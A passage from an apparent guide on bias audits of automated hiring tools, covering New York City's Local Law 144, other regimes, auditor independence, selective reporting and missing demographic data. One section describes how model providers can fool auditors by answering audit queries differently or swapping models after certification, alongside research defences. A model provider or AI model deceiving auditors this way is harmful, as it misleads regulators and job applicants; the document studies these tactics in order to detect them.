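There is also some evidence that employers withheld audits because the results were poor. Auditors told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues explain that a lawyer might recommend this because a published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a case, and the law offers employers no protection in return for publishing. They found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This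 could be because employers with poor results didn't publish them or because most tools did well, though the researchers think the second explanation is unlikely.

A missing audit should therefore count for very little either way when someone reads a company's disclosures. It would count for more if the law covered every tool that scores applicants, however much the employer relies on the score, and required employers to file their audits in a common repository. Wright and colleagues recommend both changes.

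### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

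Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from the consultancy DCI, adds that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Because these employers had at least tried to comply, the comparison is evidence that a posted audit may be defective and that the city might not notice. It cannot show how many employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. Nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing.

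The city relied mainly on complaints for leads, but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, an applicant would have to suspect that the employer had used a tool and given its score enough weight for the law to apply.

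DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives hardly any would see no such evidence whether or not employers were complying. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller said that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the city rarely used it.

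DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully. It declined to research why complaints are so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has since become the agency's commissioner, and the mayor has expanded the agency's budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The alert is a forecast by lawyers who defend companies, and most of the initiatives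 it describes concern prices and subscriptions.

The requirements of Local Law 144 appear not to have changed. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's official page on the law, mentions no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change employers' duties under Local Law 144.

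### Other legal models

New York City requires testing and publication of the results. Several American states instead prohibit discriminatory effects and let employers decide how to avoid them.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that an Illinois amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in covered employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. The amendment also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to notify employees that they use AI. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires written notice of a tool's purpose, trade name and data but does not require a bias audit. Courts and Connecticut's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias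 testing when judging a discrimination claim.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the same idea in more detail. Whether an employer did anti-bias testing can be relevant to a claim or a defence, as can the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results and what the employer did about them. An employer that found a ratio of 0.60 and ignored it could be in a weaker position than the fact that it tested would suggest. The regulations therefore give employers a reason to test well, which Local Law 144 does not, but the public may learn the result only if somebody sues.

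Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments and publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination. The state replaced that Act in 2026, so compliance guides that describe those duties are out of date.

The EU AI Act treats most hiring software as high-risk and requires different evidence for regulators, deployers and the public. The provider, usually the vendor, must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must also keep a technical file for regulators that includes the metrics it used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts. Deployers receive instructions for use, which include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". In the 2024 text, these instructions also appear in a public EU database, so some results by group could become public, but only if the vendor judged it appropriate to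 include them. The same text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for hiring systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers will need to confirm the current date before making plans.

In the UK, no law prescribes a bias audit for hiring tools. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions covers what an organisation tells the person affected and how that person can challenge the decision. An organisation may need to test for bias to meet its duties under equality and data protection law, but it has no general duty to publish the results.

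| Regime | What must be tested | Who sees the result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and both combined, every year | The employer, the auditor and anyone who finds the summary | Group sizes, rates and impact ratios |
| Illinois | No set test, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | The employer, and an agency or court in a dispute | No results; employees get notice that AI is in use |
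| Connecticut, from October 2027 | No set test; testing can count as evidence | The employer, and the commission or a court in a dispute | No results; applicants and employees get notice of the tool and its data |
| California | No set test; testing or its absence can count as evidence | The employer, and an agency or court in a dispute | No results |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Data for possible bias, and the system's performance | Regulators see the technical file; deployers see the instructions | A database entry, with results by group only if the instructions include them |
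| UK | No set test; an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data | The organisation, and the ICO if it asks | No results; affected people get information about the decision |

An employer that recruits in several of these places could use one good test in all of them, but could not reuse the same disclosure. A Connecticut notice lacks the ratios that New York requires, and a table of those ratios does not meet Connecticut's notice duty.

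### The dispute over disparate impact

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help them decide which hiring practices to investigate for disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact caused by a practice that is neutral on its face. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close charges that rested on disparate impact alone.

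The order did not repeal the underlying law. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and rejected applicants can still bring their own lawsuits. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects under state law. New York City's own rule contains the formula for the impact ratio, so auditors there would still calculate it even if the federal guidelines were withdrawn. But there is now less reason to expect that a ratio of 0.75 will lead to a federal investigation.

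The order's supporters argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their hiring by race, and that this balancing is itself discrimination. They would point to a tool like Tool A, described earlier, which makes no errors but fails the four-fifths rule. An employer worried about a lawsuit might replace it with the less accurate Tool B.

Defenders of disparate-impact law answer that a low ratio is only the first step in a case. The employer can justify its tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and Tool A would easily meet that standard. The applicant then wins only by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less adverse impact. Defenders also argue that without this liability, employers could keep barriers that serve no purpose as long as nobody could prove intent to discriminate.

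Much depends on how often employers abandon a good tool because defending it would cost too much. Published ratios don't show how often this happens, since a ratio above 0.8 may come from a fair tool, a tool adjusted to reach the threshold, or selective publication. The defenders' point about intent is strong for software, though, because a model can pick up a proxy for sex even if nobody at the vendor or the employer wants to hire fewer women. A law that required proof of intent would seldom cover such cases.

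The federal retreat also changes the incentives behind null compliance, possibly in both directions. If the EEOC is less likely to act on a poor ratio, publishing one is less risky, but so is leaving the tool unchanged. A public statement that a tool "meets the four-fifths rule" still describes a calculation, and it should not suggest that a federal agency has reviewed the tool or would approve of it.

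An employer that finds a low ratio before launch can look for a better design with less legal risk than one that discards real applicants' scores afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The city lacked the strong evidence it needed to show that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

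## Deciding who audits and what they may see

New York City requires an independent auditor but has no list of accredited ones, and in most other places an employer can pick any auditor it likes. The choice affects how far a published result can be trusted, because a company's own staff can see almost everything but have reason to be lenient, while independent outsiders often see very little.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three types of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation being audited. External auditors are outsiders it hires, under a contract that may fix the scope of the audit. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, take no money from the organisation. Companies use "third-party" more loosely. For example, HireVue mentions yearly third-party audits in its 2025 statement, although it had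 itself hired DCI as its Local Law 144 auditor.

A hired firm's contract can limit both what it examines and what it may publish. ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered a single use case, and readers had to agree not to share the report. The Cornell students who searched for New York audits and the investigators at Privacy International were not bound by such a contract, but they could use only what any member of the public could see or try. Researchers who collect data from a platform without permission may also break its terms of service or US law against unauthorised access to computers.

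### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems while still building them. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper illustrates the procedure with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

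In the first stage, *scoping*, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. For the CV tool, someone should point out at this stage that marking down employment gaps could hurt women.

During *mapping*, the auditors establish who built which part. They interview engineers, list the people involved and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for identifying how a product could fail and how badly. The smile detector could fail people with autism, or people from cultures where a photograph calls for a serious face. The child abuse tool could break up a family by raising a false alarm, or leave a child in danger by missing a real case. Which error is worse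 is a value judgment, and the auditors should learn from the interviews who made it.

During *artifact collection*, the auditors check that the documents they need exist, and can make the team write any that are missing. Two especially useful documents are the datasheet, which describes how the team collected its data and who is in it, and the model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The smile detector's datasheet would show that 78% of the people in its training photographs were 45 or younger.

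In the *testing* stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs based on their list of possible failures. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, *reflection*, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, file the whole record in a design history, and write a summary report. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces, while the child abuse project might be stopped.

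| Stage | Main documents | What they could support in public |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review, social impact assessment | That the company considered specific harms before launch |
| Mapping | List of people involved, interview notes, possible failures | Who is responsible for the tool, but nothing about its results |
| Artifact collection | Checklist, datasheet, model card | Who is in the training data, and performance by group if the card reports it |
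| Testing | Test results, ranking of risks | What the testers tried on which version, and what went wrong |
| Reflection | Repair plan, design history, summary report | Which faults the company found, and which it fixed if a retest confirms it |

Only the model card and the test results are likely to contain evidence about differences between groups, and the tests may not measure how large those differences are. If an auditor writes ten awkward CVs and the tool mishandles four, the tool has a fault, but this doesn't mean it mishandles 40% of real applicants. An employer that wants to publish an impact ratio would have to add a test designed to measure one.

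The procedure also sets no threshold for passing. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a system must come to be acceptable, but do not answer the question. The auditors judge the system against the company's own principles, so a company with vague principles can pass easily.

### The case for internal audits

Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors have advantages in access, timing and influence. They can examine training data and unfinished models that companies protect as trade secrets. They can do this before launch, whereas outsiders tend to arrive after the system has harmed people. They can also recommend changes, or advise the company to drop the product, while this is still fairly cheap. If internal auditors find in March that the CV tool penalises employment gaps, the engineers can correct it before a launch in May. An outsider might discover the same fault a year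 later in the records of women the tool rejected.

The timing argument is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence that the procedure works. The paper demonstrates it on invented clients and otherwise relies on comparisons with aviation, medicine and finance. Companies in those industries audit themselves, but under regulators who can punish them. The authors acknowledge that internal audits there are only one part of a wider system of checks. An internal auditor's influence also depends on managers who may have promised customers a launch date.

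Critics also doubt that internal auditors can be objective about their employer. Raji and colleagues accept that objectivity is difficult, and warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

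I think internal audits are a good way to catch faults, but I find them much less convincing as a reason for applicants to believe a public statement. Hiring an outside auditor does not automatically solve this. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) argue that without clear standards, a claim that a product "has been audited" is hard to verify, no matter who did the audit.

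### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

The auditor of the CV tool might get any of these:

- *Queries only.* The auditor submits CVs and records the scores, which is known as black-box access. This is enough to compare groups, change one detail at a time and try cases that have not yet come up. It does not reveal why the developers made their choices.
- *Outcome data.* Records of real applicants show how often the tool selected each group and, if they include interviews and offers, what recruiters did next. They cannot show how the tool would have scored the same person with a different name.
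- *Code and training data.* These can reveal a likely proxy for sex, a group missing from the data or a poor choice of target. They do not establish how the finished tool behaves.
- *Staff and users.* Engineers can explain their decisions, recruiters can describe how they use the scores, and applicants can report harms that nobody thought to measure. Interviews cannot supply a selection rate.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Developers can train very different models on the same data, depending on settings and chance, so clean data do not guarantee a fair model. Deeper access, such as to the training procedure, can also be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an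 early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

Black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the same system that applicants face. The paper that calls these results "guaranteed to be faithful" goes too far, and it lists manipulation among the problems it leaves open.

They are more convincing about who should bear the burden of proof. The tool discussed earlier had an impact ratio of 0.76, which was inconclusive with 100 applicants but significant with 1,000. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair until the data show otherwise, it passes on the smaller sample, so the employer benefits from sharing less data. Presuming a problem until the employer shows that any gap is small would give the employer a reason to share more. Local Law 144 calls for enough data for a "statistically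 significant" audit but does not specify which presumption applies.

### Steering the result without falsifying anything

A company can mislead readers with accurate figures if it can choose which ones to report. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe one form of this in *D-Hacking*. In discrimination-hacking, a company tries many models and picks one that happens to look fair on a particular sample, which it can do by accident. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a significant result.

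An experiment on mortgage data from Boston shows how selective reporting can mislead. Researchers trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. One type, logistic regression, had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of any other type. But in its best run the gap was only 6.7 points, and the other three types had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8 points on that division. A developer who reported only that run could truthfully present the type that was least fair on average as the fairest.

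The choice of period can have a similar effect. Suppose the CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women from January to June, then 50 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women from July to December. The women's impact ratio is 0.78 for the year, but 0.86 for the second half alone. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144 lets employers leave out certain periods if they disclose this.

A company can also choose which groups and measures to report, and *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) treats these choices as separate problems. The company can keep its measure and add or drop protected characteristics, such as by reporting sex and race but not age. Or it can keep the groups and search for a flattering measure. If a tool passes 98 of 100 men and 92 of 100 women, the impact ratio is a reassuring 0.94, yet the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

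Even a company with only one model can choose among many ways to evaluate it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied a model that predicts public health care coverage and found that these choices could produce vastly different fairness scores. They recommend a "multiverse analysis", which calculates the score under many reasonable combinations of choices so that readers can see whether the published figure is typical. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. An employer could do both with little effort by agreeing with its auditor on the version, dates, groups and measures before anyone sees a result.

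### Systems that treat auditors differently

A company can also change the system's answers when it knows an auditor is asking. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran those searches itself and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam ads than they would have with other search terms.

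The same trick would take very little effort in a fairness audit. If an auditor submits 400 CVs, half from men and half from women, and the gap in selection rates is one percentage point over the limit, the vendor needs to change only two answers to pass (0.01 × 200). The auditor might catch this if it already knows the tool's true answers for some of the CVs. If the auditor knows *k* of the *n* true answers, and the vendor changes *m* answers without knowing which ones the auditor can check, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*. With 20 known answers, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching two changes and an 88% chance of catching 40.

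Godinot and colleagues therefore want to force a dishonest vendor to falsify more answers. The vendor has to score a much larger pool of CVs and commit to the scores. The auditor then looks up a sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the vendor which CVs were chosen. To be confident of passing, the vendor must falsify answers across the whole pool. They assume a regulator can make the vendor cooperate. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead presents an auditing algorithm that tolerates some false answers, as long as the chance of corruption stays below one half.

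Neither approach stops a company from passing the audit and then deploying another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap in selection rates between groups could widen if the new model must only agree with the old one on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. To make the gap as wide as possible, the company would have to select the 500 rejected men and reject the 400 selected women, reversing 900 results. An auditor who checks 400 people can block at most 400 of these reversals, so the gap can still grow by (900 − 400) / 1,000, or 50 percentage points.

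That is a worst case, which assumes a company that can build any model and wants the most unfair one. The increases in the experiments were smaller, but the calculation shows why an audit certificate needs to be tied to a particular model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help with this because they let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *FairZK* (2025) reports a system that proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, though large language models have many times more parameters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind such proofs, and aims for a design in which even a company that tries to cheat can pass only if its model meets the standard.

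All of this assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company. In its proposed system, several auditors report over many rounds, so honest auditors can compare each new report with the record.

I still worry more about selective reporting than about systems that recognise auditors. The Meta case involved advertising. In hiring, the auditor often works from records that the employer or vendor supplies, and choosing favourable records is easier than building a tool that answers auditors differently.

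### What auditors in New York reported

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners about Local Law 144, held between July and December 2023. The team sent 42 invitations, and some of the paper's authors belonged to organisations that had commented publicly on the draft rules. The interviews cannot show how common a problem was, but they reveal difficulties that a published table of ratios would not show.

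Getting the data was a major obstacle. Employers often had to get the records from vendors, and some vendors resisted sharing them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some clients had never recorded ethnicity or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women.

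Even with full access, auditors had a lot of discretion. One complained that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of the published summary would have trouble telling if someone had.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that others had done an audit properly. Several combined these services. A few early audits were done in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent. That is hard to accept because its staff still depend on the same employer.

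Interviewees disagreed more seriously over whether an auditor may also advise the client. One had worked closely with clients to improve their data and argued that this made the audits better. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors of US public companies from selling them certain other services. Better records make a better audit, but a firm paid to fix a tool has an interest in finding that the fix worked. An employer could avoid the conflict by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to audit the tool.

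### Proposals for standards and accreditation

Proposals for AI audits borrow heavily from the common standards that financial auditors follow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which a trained and accredited auditor checks a system against public criteria drawn from a law or standard. The auditor must reach a definite conclusion and publish at least part of the result. The auditor must also have no contract with the company or, if the company pays for the audit, work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The paper's authors all worked at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from more demand.

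They allow the auditor either to test the system directly or to check evidence from tests the company ran. They base their procedure on the second approach, which costs less when the company already has an internal audit team, and argue that auditors judge tests more impartially when someone else ran them. The danger is that the auditor approves whatever the company submits. I would want the auditor to repeat at least some of the tests, since the company's evidence may leave out runs that went badly.

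Groves and colleagues want governments to set standards of practice for auditors, and they suggest an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of US public companies. They also call for legal protection for auditors who collect data and, like Wright and colleagues, for a central repository of audits. Some training courses and a professional association had appeared by 2024, but these are not the same as a revocable licence. In 2025, Verma, Padh and Thelisson still counted the lack of standard audit tools and measures among the main obstacles.

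Accreditation would make careless audits harder to sell, but it could not make up for weak criteria. Under Local Law 144, even an accredited auditor could correctly certify that an employer had met the audit requirement for a tool that selects Black women at half the rate of white men.

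## Collecting the data and dealing with what is missing

Before a tool launches, even an accredited auditor with full access has no applicant data from its use. An employer that wants an audit at that stage can use other employers' records, create fictional applicants or run a pilot. An impact ratio from any of these can be calculated correctly and still differ from the ratio the tool will have in use.

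### Historical, pooled and test data

Historical data, the records of a tool's results for real applicants, are the most direct evidence of how it treats people. Before launch, they can come only from other employers, whose applicants may have sought different jobs and whose cut-offs may have differed. Pooling records from several employers or jobs gives the auditor larger groups to compare, but a low ratio in one job can be lost in the average, and an employer using the tool for the first time has no records to add.

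Any data that doesn't come from an employer's use of the tool to assess applicants counts as test data, so readers can tell very little about the data's quality from the label. If an employer runs last year's CVs through its new tool, the results are test data, because the employer did not use the tool to assess those applicants. The tool's scores for CVs that a consultant made up are also test data. The old CVs are much better evidence of selection rates because they come from people who really applied for the job. Invented CVs can show whether the tool reacts to a name or an employment gap, but their selection rates depend on how strong the consultant chose to make the women's CVs.

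In a silent pilot, the tool scores current applicants while recruiters, who never see the scores, decide as before. The employer learns how the tool would treat its own applicants without risking anyone's job prospects. The drawback is that collecting enough data can take a long time. HireVue's 2020 rule called for at least 50 people in each group, and an employer with 100 applicants a month, 5% of them Asian, would need ten months to reach that number for Asian applicants.

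| Data available before launch | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Other employers' records | How the tool treated real applicants elsewhere | Whether this employer's applicants and cut-off would give a similar ratio |
| Last year's CVs, scored by the new tool | How the tool would have treated the employer's own applicants | Whether future applicants will be similar, and how recruiters will use the scores |
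| Invented CVs | Whether particular details change a score | Selection rates among real applicants |
| A silent pilot | How the tool scores current applicants | How recruiters will use the scores |

New York lets a user rely on test data more than once. In one of DCWP's examples, an employment agency begins using a tool four months after an audit based on test data. Six months later, it still has too few records for a statistically significant audit, so it may use test data again. If it renews the audit just before the first one expires, it could use the tool for 20 months without an audit based on data from its own applicants. The published summary must at least explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was produced.

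The law also sets no period or place for the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that the applicants in some published audits were not from New York, based on the population figures. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells auditing software, and want the law to require data from the last 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits easier to compare, but it would shrink the samples and could push more employers towards test data.

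They also object to the rule that lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. According to their census figures for New York City, six of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity would fall below that limit even if applicants mirrored the city's population exactly. These are men and women who are Native American, Pacific Islander or of two or more races.

### What 116 published audits contained

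Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The work took hundreds of hours, and some audits disappeared during that time because employers or auditors posted new ones at the same web address.

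Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The team could not identify the type in the other 9%. Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. One audit generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns random numbers. If an auditor gives random scores to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. In another audit based on test data, every group had the same selection rate.

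An audit that used historical data could still tell readers little about the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". All the duplicates they found were in audits by DCI, and all but one of those audits described HireVue tools. The team could not establish the cause in every case, but pooling data from several employers is a plausible and lawful explanation. The results in JetBlue's audit could therefore come mostly from people who applied to other employers.

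In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured White applicants over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern.

This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8, because they counted ratios and Gerchick's team counted audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios are low, that averages almost one per audit. An employer could truthfully write that 22 of its 23 ratios were above 0.8 without reporting the remaining one.

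Many reports also lacked basic information:

- 83% of audits had no race or sex data for some applicants, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they had it for.
- In 86%, the team could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.
- In 62%, they could not identify the job.
- 54% had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways.

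The team found 2024 renewals for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those renewals appeared to use data from the same period as the reports they replaced.

Companies still drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An audit based entirely on test data marked every result in green, for "clear". One auditor passed tools in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

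These figures describe only the audits that companies published and researchers found, so they can't show how many hiring tools have low ratios.

### How far missing answers can move a ratio

Suppose the CV tool selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so B's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants left the question about race blank. Assume they all belong to A or B.

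Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds for such cases by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. They suppose first that the tool rejected them all and then that it selected them all, and they leave the other group's rate unchanged:

- lowest rate for B: 90 / (200 + 100) = 0.30, which gives a ratio of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60
- highest rate for B: (90 + 100) / (200 + 100) = 0.633, which gives a ratio of 0.633 / 0.50 = 1.27

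At a ratio of 1.27, B would have the higher selection rate, and A's ratio would be 0.50 / 0.633 = 0.79, just under four-fifths. On these figures alone, the employer can't rule out adverse impact against either group.

When the team applied this method to published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The team does not expect all the applicants with missing data to come from one group, so the 70% is best read as the share of results for which the published figures do not rule out a ratio below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix as the known ones, 25 of the 100 in the example would belong to B, and B's lowest possible ratio would be (90 / 225) / 0.50 = 0.80. Under that assumption, the share of published ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%, but the team's review of research on demographic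 data suggested that the assumption was unlikely to hold for real applicants.

The employer can narrow the range because it knows what happened to the 100 applicants, even if it doesn't know their race. Say the tool selected 45 of them and rejected 55. The extreme cases are now:

- *Worst for B.* All 55 rejected applicants belong to B and all 45 selected ones to A. B's rate is 90 / 255 = 0.353, A's is 345 / 645 = 0.535, and B's ratio is 0.66.
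- *Best for B.* All 45 selected applicants belong to B and all 55 rejected ones to A. B's rate is 135 / 245 = 0.551, A's is 300 / 655 = 0.458, and B's ratio is 1.20.

These bounds are joint because anyone who is not in B must be in A, so both rates change together. They are tighter because the first method allowed for the tool having rejected or selected all 100, and the employer knows that neither happened. If the employer did not know the outcomes, assigning the unknown applicants to either group would still give 0.60 and 1.27 in this example.

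The employer still cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8 for B, but it can now do so for A, whose lowest possible ratio is 0.458 / 0.551 = 0.83. Outsiders could do the same calculation if the employer published one more number, the 45. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants but not their selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require both the rate and the bounds.

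Auditors can also combine separate records when no file links race to the tool's results. An employer might have the results by postcode in one file and the racial mix of applicants by postcode in another. Many complete tables would fit both files, and an auditor can calculate the fairness measure for each. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) tested this approach and found that the resulting range of values consistently contained the true value, and that the average over the possible tables was close to it. The tests used few variables and only one type of fairness measure, so it is unclear how well the method would work on messier hiring records.

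### Asking applicants and guessing from names

The simplest way to learn applicants' race and sex is to ask them. The answers reflect how people describe themselves, but some applicants will decline to answer, and those who expect discrimination may be especially likely to decline. An employer that asks only the people it interviews won't have this data for those the tool rejected, so it would do better to ask everyone on the application form and keep the answers from recruiters.

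When a person's race is missing from the data, American researchers and regulators often infer it from the person's name and address. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, BISG multiplies the surname's frequency within the group by the group's share of the local population, then scales the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

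Suppose 0.1% of group A and 0.3% of group B have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is 80% A and 20% B. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.0008 for A and 0.0006 for B, so the probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.0006 / 0.0014, or 43%. An analyst who must pick one group will choose A, and for every 100 such applicants will misclassify about 43 members of B.

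Chasalow and colleagues show what this does to a comparison of two groups in the same area, if a person's name has no effect on the outcome once race and place are known:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" labels that are wrong − share of "B" labels that are wrong)

Errors in group labels can make a tool look fairer than it is. If the true gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points, and 20% of the A labels and 10% of the B labels are wrong, the measured gap is only 7 points.

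Keeping the probabilities that a person belongs to each racial group, instead of assigning the person to one group, reduces some errors. In Florida's voter file, where people state their own race, assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Using the probabilities reduced these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

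Even when the count of each group is accurate, the measured gap between them may not be. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the usual estimates based on these probabilities are biased unless race makes no difference among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. For the estimates to be unbiased, a Black applicant and a White applicant named Johnson from the same street would need the same chance of selection, which is close to what the audit is meant to test. Chasalow and colleagues prefer methods that instead assume names make no difference once race and place are known. This assumption is more plausible for voting or health than for a tool that reads CVs, because the tool may react to the name itself. If it does, the formula above no longer holds, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

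The mistakes also follow a pattern. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassifies 15.1% of Florida voters and often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. In small-business lending, such errors distorted measured gaps in approval rates by up to 43%. They could also distort an audit of a CV tool, since the applicants BISG mislabels may have the degrees and job titles that the tool rewards.

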